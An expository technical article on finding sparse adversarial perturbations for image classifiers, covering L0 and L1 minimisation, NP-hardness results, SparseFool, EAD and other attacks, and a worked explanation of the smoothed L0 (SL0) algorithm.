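# Smoothed L0 Minimisation and Iterative Sparsification-Projection for Finding Sparse Adversarial Perturbations

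## Adversarial perturbations that change few elements, and why they are hard to find

A sparse adversarial perturbation is a change to a few of the numbers in a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. For an image classifier, changing a handful of pixels can be enough. Searching for the smallest such change resembles an older problem in signal processing, that of finding a vector that satisfies some condition with as few non-zero elements as possible. Researchers have taken ideas from two families of algorithms for that problem, smoothed L0 minimisation (SL0) and iterative sparsification-projection (ISP), to design attacks that measure how robust neural networks are. Both families work with the number of non-zero elements, or a close approximation to it, whereas the usual method minimises the sum of absolute values, which is much easier.

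### Classifiers and white-box tests

An image classifier takes a vector x of n numbers, the colour or brightness values of the image, each between 0 and 1. It computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Let y be the correct class and f(x) the predicted one. An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ, of the same length as x, that turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so that f(x) = y but f(x + δ) ≠ y.

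In a white-box test, the tester has the whole model, including its architecture and trained weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how fast each logit would change if a given input element changed slightly. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's outputs. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) adopts the white-box setting because it suits worst-case evaluation. A perturbation that works proves that changing that many elements can make the model err, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded, so weak attacks make models look more robust than they are.

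A sparse test changes only a few elements of the input but can give them any valid value, whereas most tests change every element slightly, which produces faint noise across the whole image. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) suggest in *SparseFool* that sparse changes could correspond to real-world features such as raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign, or scattered flowers in a crop field that cause a drone to spray pesticide in the wrong place. Cinà and colleagues add that sparse attacks can expose weaknesses that dense-noise tests don't examine, and can show which inputs a decision depends on most. Sparse changes are often easy to see because they concentrate a lot of distortion in a few pixels, so a sparse test is a poor way to assess vulnerability to invisible tampering.

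### Four measures of size

Researchers measure a perturbation with one of four norms. The table applies them to a sparse vector and a dense one.

| Norm | Definition | (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero elements | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of absolute values | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L-infinity | largest absolute value | 0.4 | 0.1 |

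The dense vector is smaller by every measure except the number of nonzero elements, so an attack that minimises L2 or L-infinity would select it. This count, written ‖δ‖₀, is called the L0 norm only by custom, since doubling a vector doubles any true norm but leaves the count unchanged.

The count also depends on whether it measures pixels or elements. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each, which gives 1,024 pixels and 3,072 elements. An attack that changes the red value of one pixel and all three values of another changes four elements in two pixels. An attack with a budget of 24 elements could use it all on as few as eight pixels or as many as 24.

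Published results use both units. Cinà and colleagues count element-wise, treating each colour value as separate. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, count pixel-wise. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the pixel is the right unit for a two-dimensional image. They also count group-wise, in blocks of neighbouring pixels, because scattered single pixels do not mark out a region that the network relies on. In greyscale images, such as the 28 × 28 handwritten digits of MNIST, each of the 784 pixels is a single element, so the element-wise and pixel-wise counts are equal. For colour images, two L0 figures may differ by a factor of up to three solely because they use different units.

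### The attack as an optimisation problem

The problem that a sparse attack tries to solve is:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The box constraint requires every element of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1. An attack that uses dense noise can nearly ignore it, since few elements come close to the limits. The constraint matters much more for sparse attacks, which change their few elements by large amounts. Modas and colleagues tried an attack that minimises the L1 norm without regard to the box, on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It fooled the network on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the altered values back to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%. Values in stored images must also be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Heshmati and colleagues leave this restriction out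 of the optimisation and round the values at the end.

The problem above is untargeted, so any wrong class counts as success. In a targeted attack, the wrong class t is chosen in advance, and the perturbation must satisfy f(x + δ) = t. Every successful targeted perturbation also solves the untargeted problem, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one. Counts of changed elements from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

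It is also a minimum-norm problem, because the attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. A fixed-budget attack instead receives a number k and looks for any perturbation with ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k that causes an error. Testers measure both kinds by attack success rate, the share of tested inputs for which the attack finds an error, often within a stated budget. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the success rate at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each. When Cinà and colleagues compared the two, they ran the fixed-budget attacks separately at 24, 50 and 100 elements. They also stopped their own minimum-norm attack as soon as it met the budget, to avoid further computation after it had succeeded.

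### Why gradients and brute force both fail

White-box attacks generally use gradient descent, repeatedly computing and making the small change that would most improve the objective. But the gradient of the number of non-zero elements doesn't show which element an attack could drop. In the vector (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4), changing 0.3 to 0.29 or even 0.01 leaves the count at 2. The derivative with respect to any non-zero element is therefore zero. At zero, the count jumps by one and has no derivative.

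The misclassification constraint is also a step function, since a prediction is either right or wrong, but it has a natural continuous substitute. This is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Gradient descent can reduce the margin. The number of changed elements has no such natural substitute, so researchers have to construct one, such as smoothed L0.

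*A fast approach for overcomplete sparse decomposition based on smoothed ℓ0 norm* (Mohimani, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2008), which set out SL0 in full, attributes a further weakness to the same discontinuity, which makes any method that relies on the exact count of nonzero elements very sensitive to noise. Adding 0.001 to every element of a sparse vector raises that count to the full length of the vector, though for most purposes the vector has not changed.

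Without gradients, one could try every set of elements in turn. Once the set is fixed, choosing values for its elements is an ordinary continuous problem, but there are very many sets. In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) count 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels in an MNIST image, 2.4 × 10¹² of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ of six, and they judge plain enumeration infeasible beyond two pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 elements, which gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ sets of five.

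Exact methods exist and have improved quickly. They come from verification, which tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget can change the prediction. Their main technique is to rule out many sets of pixels at once. If no change to a particular 40 pixels can alter the prediction, then no change to any five of them can, so one proof covers 658,008 sets. Deng and colleagues combine this idea with a more flexible way of splitting the problem. At a budget of five pixels, their verifier proved robustness in 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and in 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier proved robustness in 42.5% and 61.4% of cases, respectively.

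### The older twin: sparse solutions of linear equations

Signal processing met the same difficulty in a simpler setting. Take a system of linear equations As = x, where the matrix A and the vector x are known and s is unknown. If there are fewer equations than unknowns and the equations are independent, infinitely many vectors s satisfy the system, and the task is to find the one with the fewest non-zero elements:

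minimise ‖s‖₀ over s, subject to As = x

The equation s₁ + 2s₂ = 2 shows that the solution with the smallest L2 norm need not be the sparsest. The smallest-norm solution is (0.4, 0.8), in which both elements are nonzero, while (2, 0) and (0, 1) each have only one nonzero element. Mohimani and colleagues motivate the general problem of finding sparse solutions with source separation, where a few sensors each record a mixture of many sources. If only a few sources are active at any moment, the sparsest solution is the natural guess at which ones.

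Throughout, m is the number of equations, n the number of unknowns and k the number of non-zero elements, so A has m rows and n columns, with m < n. The survey *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues, 2021) uses the same letters. Mohimani and colleagues use m and n the other way round, so formulas from their paper need the two swapped. In an attack, n is the number of input elements. The letter x is the right-hand side of the equations in the first problem and the clean image in an attack. The sparse unknown is s in the equations and δ in an attack.

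The goal in both problems is to find the vector with the fewest non-zero elements in an admissible set. For the equations, this set is flat and a formula describes it completely. For an attack, it is the set of perturbations that cause an error and satisfy the box constraint. Its edge is the network's decision boundary, which may curve, and a tester can locate it only by running the network.

### What NP-hardness settles

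Finding the sparsest solution of a linear system is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick algorithm for it would give a quick algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

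*Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) considers the version in which As need only be within a set distance of x. The proof that this version is NP-hard uses exact cover by 3-sets, a problem already known to be as hard as any in NP. Given m items, where m is a multiple of three, and a list of n triples of items, the problem is to decide whether some of the triples contain every item exactly once. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues) uses a simple construction. A has one row per item and one column per triple, with a 1 wherever the triple contains the item and a 0 elsewhere, and x is all ones. Each non-zero element of s affects only three rows, and all m rows must come out as 1, so any solution needs at least m/3 non-zero elements. If a solution has exactly m/3, its triples cannot overlap, so they form an exact cover. Conversely,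 any exact cover gives such a solution. A method that always finds the sparsest s can therefore always solve exact cover by 3-sets.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard when s is restricted to non-negative values. They also cite a proof that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a number of non-zero elements within a factor slightly below ln n of the minimum.

These results concern the worst case over all systems, and a particular system may be easy to solve. Tillmann and colleagues built one with 192 equations, 384 unknowns and a solution with 30 non-zero elements, and solved it exactly on a laptop. A general-purpose solver took 3.5 to 544 seconds, depending on how tightly they limited the size of the elements. The fastest run relied on knowing the largest element of the solution. A solver they adapted to the problem took 15.6 seconds without any such limit. Their general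 impression from the literature is that good or even optimal solutions can often be found, but proving them optimal remains hard.

The theorem also concerns linear equations, not neural networks, and papers on attacks tend to overlook this. Cinà and colleagues, for example, support the claim that minimum-L0 attacks are NP-hard with a 1997 proof about linear approximation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) offers more relevant support. It studies networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose internal units are ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z, and asks whether flipping at most k inputs can change the output. That question is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. The same question is easy for a linear classifier. One can rank the inputs by how far flipping each one moves the score towards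 the other class, flip the top k, and check whether the prediction changes. Sorting is enough because each input contributes to a linear score independently of the rest, whereas hidden layers can make the effect of flipping one input depend on the others.

An attack can aim to change few elements, but it usually cannot prove that no smaller perturbation would work. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the median perturbation that Cinà and colleagues found changed 11 to 32 elements, depending on the network. Exact verifiers have so far worked for perturbations of up to about five or six pixels, mostly on small networks, so the true minimum is unknown for many of those images.

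## The L1 relaxation and where it does not give the fewest changes

The standard way around the L0 norm is to minimise the L1 norm instead. For linear equations, the resulting problem is basis pursuit:

minimise ‖s‖₁ over s, subject to As = x

*Microlocal Analysis of the Geometric Separation Problem* (2010) traces basis pursuit to work with Scott Shaobing Chen on signals built from two sets of basis vectors, such as spikes and sine waves. The name refers to how the solution picks one basis from the many in the combined collection.

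Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, motivate the switch from L0 to L1 with the sum of |sⱼ|ᵖ over all elements. As p shrinks towards 0, each non-zero term tends to 1, so the sum tends to the L0 norm. For p below 1 the sum is not convex, and a search can get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. At p = 1 the sum is the L1 norm, which is convex, so under linear constraints every local minimum is global.

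### A linear program with sparse solutions

Absolute values are not linear, so *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaces each |sⱼ| in the objective with a new variable tⱼ. It requires tⱼ ≥ |sⱼ|, which is the pair of linear conditions tⱼ ≥ sⱼ and tⱼ ≥ −sⱼ, and minimises the sum of the tⱼ. Minimisation pushes each tⱼ down until it equals |sⱼ|, so the solution is unchanged. With the objective and constraints all linear, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. Mohimani and colleagues designed SL0 as a faster alternative to such programs.

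The earlier example, s₁ + 2s₂ = 2, shows why L1 solutions tend to be sparse. The smallest L1 norm is 1, at (0, 1), whereas the solution with the smallest L2 norm, (0.4, 0.8), has an L1 norm of 1.2. A unit of s₂ contributes twice as much to the left-hand side as a unit of s₁ but adds the same amount to the L1 norm, so any nonzero s₁ makes the L1 norm larger than necessary. The L2 norm squares each element, so large elements increase it disproportionately, which favours using both elements.

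With m equations, basis pursuit always has a solution with at most m non-zero elements. Suppose a solution has more. The columns of A for its non-zero elements have length m, so they are linearly dependent, and one can change those elements while keeping As = x. For small changes the L1 norm varies linearly, so at least one direction does not increase it. Continuing in that direction brings some element to zero, and one can repeat the argument until at most m non-zero elements remain. This is a weak guarantee, since the sparsest solution may have far fewer than m.

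### When basis pursuit finds the sparsest solution

A stronger guarantee needs conditions on A, including a minimum number of equations. Chou and colleagues show that a system needs at least 2k equations to single out every vector with k non-zero elements.

Basis pursuit recovers every vector with at most k non-zero elements if and only if A has the null space property of order k. This property requires that, for every non-zero vector v with Av = 0 and every choice of k positions, the absolute values of v in those positions sum to less than the absolute values elsewhere. To see why this suffices, let s be a vector with at most k non-zero elements. Every other solution has the form s + v. Moving from s to s + v lowers the L1 norm by at most the sum of |v| over the positions where s is non-zero, and raises it by exactly the sum of |v| over the rest. The rise is larger than the fall, so s has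 the smallest L1 norm. *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements* (2009) credits the version for one fixed set of positions to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen.

Two stricter conditions are often more convenient. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns of A. If it is small enough relative to 1/k, the null space property follows, but *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that guarantees of this kind need a number of equations that grows with k². The restricted isometry property, which Candès and Tao (2005), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced, requires A to roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector:

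(1 − c)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Az‖₂² ≤ (1 + c)‖z‖₂² for every z with at most 2k non-zero elements

Chou and colleagues give 1/√2, about 0.71, as the best possible threshold for c, below which recovery is exact. A matrix of independent Gaussian entries meets such a condition with overwhelming probability, even when k is a fixed fraction of m. If one relaxes As = x to allow for noise in x, the same property also keeps the error proportional to that noise. The L1 norm is therefore an excellent substitute for the count in large random systems.

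### DeepFool, SparseFool and the box

A neural network does not come with linear equations, so an attack has to construct them. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) replaces the classifier with a linear approximation at the current point. The approximate decision boundary is then a hyperplane, and DeepFool moves to the nearest point on it in the L2 norm. It repeats this until the prediction changes.

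The same loop with the L1 norm gives L1-DeepFool. The L1-nearest point on a hyperplane differs from the current point only in the element whose weight (gradient) is largest in absolute value. Suppose the score must change by 2 and the largest weight is 3. The element must then move by 0.67. If it can move only 0.1 before it reaches the edge of the valid range, clipping reduces the score change from 2 to 0.3. This is why L1-DeepFool performed so badly when Modas and colleagues clipped its results to the valid range. Clipping inside the loop did not help either, probably because the next iteration can select the same element again even though it cannot move any further.

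SparseFool handles the box explicitly:

1. Run ordinary L2 DeepFool from the current image to find a nearby point on the decision boundary.
2. Compute the gradient there of the wrong class's logit minus the correct one's. This gives the weights w and a flat approximation to the boundary.
3. Take the unused element with the largest |w|, move it as far as the approximation requires, and clip it. If the image has not reached the flat boundary, mark the element as used and take the next one.
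4. If the network's prediction has still not changed, start again from the new image.

SparseFool relies on earlier findings that decision boundaries curve little near real images. Because the boundaries are flat only locally, one pass often does not cross the boundary. SparseFool therefore aims at a point λ times as far away as the estimated boundary. As λ increases from 1, failures become rarer and runs shorter, but the perturbations become less sparse. λ is the method's only setting, and Modas and colleagues used 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10.

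The SparseFool paper compares its attack with two earlier ones. JSMA greedily changes the pixels with the most influence on the output. The one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search, and in this comparison it could change as many pixels as it needed. The table gives the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image.

| Network and dataset | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
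|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66%, 0.14 s | 4.85%, 0.66 s | 9.43%, 310 s |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07%, 0.34 s | 2.25%, 6.28 s | 0.15%, 103 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27%, 0.69 s | 3.91%, 8.73 s | 0.20%, 167 s |

SparseFool succeeded on at least 99.9% of images in every row. The comparison is a little unfair to JSMA, which had to aim at a randomly chosen wrong class. The one-pixel attack was so slow that it was tested on only 100 images. On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool changed between 0.14% and 0.29% of pixels in 5 to 10 seconds, with 100% success. Random changes to a similar number of elements succeeded on 10% to 18% of images.

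On CIFAR-10, though, the one-pixel attack needed one or two pixels, while SparseFool needed 11 to 13. Modas and colleagues say that SparseFool's solutions are often suboptimal because it solves an L1 problem on a linearised network, and that they accept this in exchange for speed.

### One constraint and a box

The linearised problem is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much of the shortfall comes from the L1 norm itself. Let wᵢ be the weight of element i and b the amount by which the score must rise. The perturbation δ must satisfy Σwᵢδᵢ = b, with every element of x + δ between 0 and 1.

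That is one equation, so the recovery guarantees do not apply, because identifying even a vector with a single non-zero element takes two equations. The null space property also fails. With weights (3, 2), adding the vector (2, −3) leaves the score unchanged, and the vector's second element is larger in magnitude than its first.

The L1 answer can still be correct without the guarantee. In signal processing, the goal is usually to recover one particular vector, whereas an attack can use any perturbation with the fewest changes. Without the box constraint, changing one element by a large enough amount is always sufficient, and the L1 solution changes exactly one (unless weights tie).

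The box changes this. Let the room of an element be the distance it can move in the direction that raises the score: 1 − xᵢ if its weight is positive, and xᵢ if it is negative. Take three elements and a required rise of 2:

| Element | Weight | Room | Weight × room | Change with the smallest L1 norm | A smallest set of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.85 | 1 |
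| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the first element raises the score by 3 per unit, and changing the second raises it by 2 per unit, so L1 minimisation moves the first element by its full range of 0.1. This raises the score by 0.3, and moving the second element by 0.85 provides the remaining 1.7 of the required 2. This solution changes two elements and has an L1 norm of 0.95. Moving only the second element, by its full range of 1, also raises the score by 2, but L1 minimisation does not select this single change because its norm is 1.

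The L1 solution can make arbitrarily many more changes than necessary. With six elements like the first, it changes all six as far as allowed, for a rise of 1.8, and changes an element with weight 2 by 0.1. That makes seven changes with an L1 norm of 0.7, although one change would still be enough.

Sorting finds the fewest changes here, as it does for a linear classifier whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Each element can raise the score by at most its weight times its room, |wᵢ| × roomᵢ, so adding elements in decreasing order of this product until the total reaches b gives the minimum number of changes. If the total exceeds b, the last element can be changed by less than its full room. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses the same ranking in a verifier to compute exactly how far a linear function can move when at most k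 inputs change. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) proves that the best way to use an L1 budget inside the box is to fill elements in decreasing order of |wᵢ| alone.

Both rankings need only a sort, so the usual reason for accepting the L1 norm, that the count is too hard to minimise, does not apply to the linearised problem. Minimising the count is NP-hard when many equations must be satisfied at once.

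The two rankings agree when every element has the same room, as in a uniformly mid-grey image, or when the useful room is either 0 or 1, as in a purely black-and-white image. MNIST digits are nearly black-and-white, while colour photographs have many intermediate values. SparseFool's inner loop follows the L1 order, so it would change two elements in the three-element example.

### A better-fitting convex set

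The fault lies with the plain L1 norm more than with convexity. The images that differ from x in at most k elements form a non-convex set. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work out its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For greyscale images, the hull consists of the points in the box that satisfy

Σ |δᵢ| / roomᵢ ≤ k

where the room is measured in the direction of the change. This is an L1 norm that counts each change as a fraction of the largest one available. In the three-element example, the two-change solution scores 0.1/0.1 + 0.85/1 = 1.85, and the single full change scores 1. Minimising the scaled sum inside the box is still a linear program, and it fills elements in order of weight times room, so with one linear constraint it gives the fewest changes.

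The box is still essential because, without it, the scaled L1 set lets one element move k times as far as its room permits, which is the same flaw as in L1-DeepFool. As the number of elements grows, the volume outside the box becomes negligible, but the set's corners still lie outside the box, and linear functions take their extreme values at corners. In one of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's examples, with two changes allowed, the lower bound on a neuron is −10.6 with the box and −19.15 without it. For budgets above four pixels, ignoring the budget and using the whole box worked better in their tests than using the scaled L1 set alone. The exact ranking made an existing verifier 3.16 times as fast on average on its hardest benchmarks.

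### Curved boundaries

All of this holds for a linear score. When the network is not linear, the L1 norm is still convex, but the set of perturbations that cause an error generally isn't, so a search can get stuck in a local minimum. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a ReLU network with N neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest L1 norm of an adversarial perturbation to within a factor of about ln N unless P = NP. For networks, replacing the L0 norm with the L1 norm therefore changes the objective and still leaves a problem that is intractable in the worst case.

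Sparse attacks also make the linear approximation less reliable than dense ones do, because they change a few elements by large amounts. SparseFool computes its weights at a boundary point reached by a dense L2 perturbation, and a sparse perturbation may end up far from there. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) object in *GreedyFool* that SparseFool assumes the effects of pixels add up and changes each chosen pixel only once per pass. Their attack recomputes the gradient after each addition, adjusts all the chosen pixels together, and then removes those it doesn't need. With the full colour range available, it changed a median of 27 pixels on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.5 and 13 for SparseFool.

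That result doesn't show that SparseFool changes more pixels because it ranks them by weight alone, since GreedyFool also ranks pixels by gradient, adjusted for how visible a change would be, and ignores how far each pixel can change before it reaches its limit. GreedyFool's advantage must come largely from recomputing the gradient and from its removal stage. In practice, then, the curvature of the decision boundary may add more to SparseFool's pixel count than the choice of norm does.

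PGD₀, another attack that works directly with the count, also did better than SparseFool in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced it in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. It alternates gradient steps with a projection that keeps at most k changed pixels. On ImageNet, with a budget of 100 pixels and the full colour range, PGD₀ succeeded on 78.8% of images and SparseFool on 56.0%. *Sparse-RS* (2020), however, describes SparseFool's perturbations as comparable to those of L0 attacks.

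### The elastic-net attack

An attack can also minimise the L1 norm without building a flat boundary. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, start from an existing L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner and add an L1 term:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here g is a penalty that applies when the target class does not yet have the highest logit, c weights that penalty, and β weights the L1 norm. The mixture of L1 and squared L2 terms is called an elastic net. Each iteration takes a gradient step on everything except the L1 term. It then shrinks each element's change by β, resets any change no larger than β to zero, and clips the result to the box. With β = 0, the objective is the same as in the original L2 attack.

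On CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded on every image when aimed at a random wrong class. EAD lowered the average L1 norm from 13.62 to 6.07, while the L2 norm rose from 0.39 to 0.61 and the largest single change from 0.04 to 0.17. On ImageNet, the L1 norm fell from 232 to 41.

These figures suggest that EAD concentrates its changes, but Chen and colleagues' main results do not include the number of changed elements. A vector with k non-zero elements has an L1 norm of at most √k times its L2 norm, so the CIFAR-10 averages imply that EAD changes at least about 100 of the 3,072 elements and the L2 attack at least about 1,200. These estimates are rough because the inequality holds for each image separately, not for averages. Still, 100 elements is a lot for an attack whose L1 norm is about 6, since six elements moved across their full range would have the same norm.

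### Where the L1 norm is the right measure

L1 attacks are most useful when speed matters more than changing as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool ran roughly 240 to 300 times as fast as the one-pixel attack, and it has only one setting to choose. EAD needs more computation (nine searches of 1,000 steps each in the published tests), but its perturbations transferred well to other models. On MNIST, EAD perturbations computed on an undefended network fooled a separately defended one in nearly 99% of cases, compared with at most 88% for the L2 attack.

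The L1 norm is also a sensible limit in its own right when the total amount of change matters. Croce and Hein study this setting on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 12. They calculate that, for an image with uniformly random values, the steepest step within a budget of ε usually changes more than 2ε elements, which here means more than 24. This is because an element can move by only one half on average before it reaches the end of its range, so each unit of budget allows about two full changes.

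The box matters for this goal too. Earlier attacks projected a perturbation onto the L1 budget and then clipped it, which can leave part of the budget unused and make some permitted perturbations unreachable. Croce and Hein derive the exact projection onto both constraints at once, which takes essentially the same amount of computation. They combined this projection with steps of adaptive sparsity in an attack, and used it to show that earlier tests had overestimated robustness to L1 perturbations. By training on the attack's output, they also produced the most L1-robust CIFAR-10 classifier published at that point.

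## Smoothed L0: counting non-zero elements with a smooth function

Smoothed L0 (SL0) keeps the number of non-zero elements as its objective, rather than switching to the L1 norm, but smooths the jump at zero so that gradient descent can minimise it. *Fast Sparse Representation Based on Smoothed L0 Norm* (Mohimani, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2007) introduced the algorithm and reported that it ran about a hundred times as fast as a leading L1 solver, with the same or better accuracy. However, the smoothed function is not convex, so SL0 lacks a linear program's guarantee of finding the true minimum.

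### A differentiable count

The smoothed count replaces the jump with a curve:

Σ (1 − exp(−sᵢ² / 2σ²))

The smoothing width σ sets the scale below which an element hardly counts. The table shows how much a single element s adds.

| s | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
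| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The value depends only on the ratio of s to σ. An element equal to σ adds 0.39, one three times as large as σ adds 0.99, and one a tenth as large as σ adds 0.005. Mohimani and colleagues instead maximise the sum of exp(−sᵢ²/2σ²), which approximates the number of zeros. This is equivalent to minimising the smoothed count of non-zero elements.

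The smoothed count is also far less sensitive to noise. With σ = 0.1, adding 0.001 to every element of (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4) raises the smoothed count only from 1.9886 to 1.9890, while the exact count rises from 2 to 4.

Other curves also work, such as the one the σ-zero attack later adopted, which adds s²/(s² + σ²) for each element. This term equals 0.5 at s = σ and 0.9 at s = 3σ, and reaches 0.99 only at about s = 10σ. For large s, its slope falls in proportion to 1/s³, whereas the slope of the Gaussian version falls exponentially. Gradient descent on this alternative therefore continues to noticeably shrink elements several times larger than σ, which the Gaussian version leaves almost unchanged.

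### From least squares to the exact count

As σ tends to 0, the contribution of every non-zero element tends to 1 while zero elements still contribute 0, so the smoothed count tends to the L0 norm.

At the other extreme, when σ is much larger than every element, the exponent is tiny and 1 − exp(−z) is close to z. The smoothed count is then close to

‖s‖₂² / 2σ²

Dividing by 2σ² does not change which solution is smallest, so as σ grows, the minimiser tends to the solution of As = x with the smallest L2 norm, often called the least-squares solution. Mohimani and colleagues prove this for both the Gaussian curve and s²/(s² + σ²). A simple matrix formula gives this solution, so the problem is easy when σ is very large.

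Minimising the smooth function gets harder as σ shrinks. Each Gaussian term is convex while |s| is below σ and concave beyond it. If σ exceeds every element in magnitude, the sum is convex around the current point. Once some elements are larger than σ, the sum can have several local minima, and a great many when σ is very small.

SL0 handles this with graduated non-convexity, which Mohimani and colleagues take from Blake and Zisserman's 1987 book *Visual Reconstruction*. The algorithm solves the problem for a large σ, then lowers σ a little and starts the next search from the previous solution. If the minimum has moved only slightly, the new search starts close to it and should not end at a different local minimum. This argument is plausible but is not a proof. The algorithm's web page, Sharif University of Technology's *Smoothed L0 (SL0) Algorithm for Sparse Decomposition*, puts it as "we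 hope to not get trapped".

### The algorithm line by line

1. Start from the solution with the smallest L2 norm, s = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹x.
2. Choose a decreasing list of values for σ and take the largest.
3. Replace each element sᵢ with sᵢ − μ sᵢ exp(−sᵢ²/2σ²), where μ is a constant.
4. Project the result back onto the solutions of the equations: s ← s − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(As − x).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, usually three.
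6. Move to the next σ, keeping the current s, and go back to step 3. After the last σ, return s.

Step 3 is gradient descent on the smoothed count. With μ = 1, it moves an element much smaller than σ almost to zero and hardly changes one much larger than σ, so it works rather like a threshold. The result usually no longer satisfies As = x. Step 4 moves it to the nearest vector that does, which generally changes every element, including those that step 3 just set close to zero. SL0 is fast mainly because the matrix Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ stays the same throughout, so the program computes it once and each later iteration needs only a few matrix-vector multiplications.

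The gradient of the smoothed count with respect to sᵢ is (sᵢ/σ²) exp(−sᵢ²/2σ²), but step 3 has no division by σ² because SL0 multiplies the gradient by a step size of μσ². Halving σ and every element of s together leaves the smoothed count unchanged, so the step should be half as long to match the new scale. The gradient, however, doubles, because the same change in the count now happens over half the distance. The step size must therefore fall to a quarter, in proportion to σ². With a fixed step size, the steps would be too short at first and would greatly overshoot at the end.

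Mohimani and colleagues suggest setting μ to about 1 or somewhat more, so that a single step brings most elements below σ close to zero. They used 2.5 in their experiments.

SL0 starts with σ at two to four times the largest element of the starting vector. At four times, no element adds more than 0.04 to the smoothed count, so a larger σ would make almost no difference. Each later σ is the previous one times a constant c between 0.5 and 1. The last σ depends on the noise. If the small elements of the true vector are exactly zero, σ can go as low as the desired accuracy requires. If they are small but non-zero, σ should stop at one to two times their standard deviation, because below that level SL0 starts to count noise as signal.

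In SL0, the search at each σ only needs to get close enough to the minimum for the next search to start near the right minimum, so it is not run to convergence. In tests by Mohimani and colleagues, accuracy stopped improving after a few steps per σ, while running time kept growing in proportion to the number of steps.

### A system that SL0 solves

Take two equations in three unknowns:

s₁ + s₃ = 1 and s₂ + s₃ = 1

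Every solution has the form (1 − t, 1 − t, t) for some number t. The sparsest is (0, 0, 1), at t = 1. SL0 starts from the solution with the smallest L2 norm, which is (0.333, 0.333, 0.667), at t = 0.667.

With σ = 0.5 and μ = 1, the gradient step changes this vector to (0.066, 0.066, 0.393). The first two elements lose 80% of their value, but the third loses only 41% because it is larger than σ. The projection then makes the vector satisfy the equations again, giving (0.247, 0.247, 0.753), so t has risen from 0.667 to 0.753. Another step, with σ = 0.25, raises t to 0.852.

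If σ keeps halving after every step, t stalls at 0.921. By then σ is well below the first two elements, which are still 0.079, and the gradient step no longer affects them. Taking three steps at each σ avoids this, and t reaches 0.860 at σ = 0.5, 0.993 at 0.25 and 0.9997 at 0.125.

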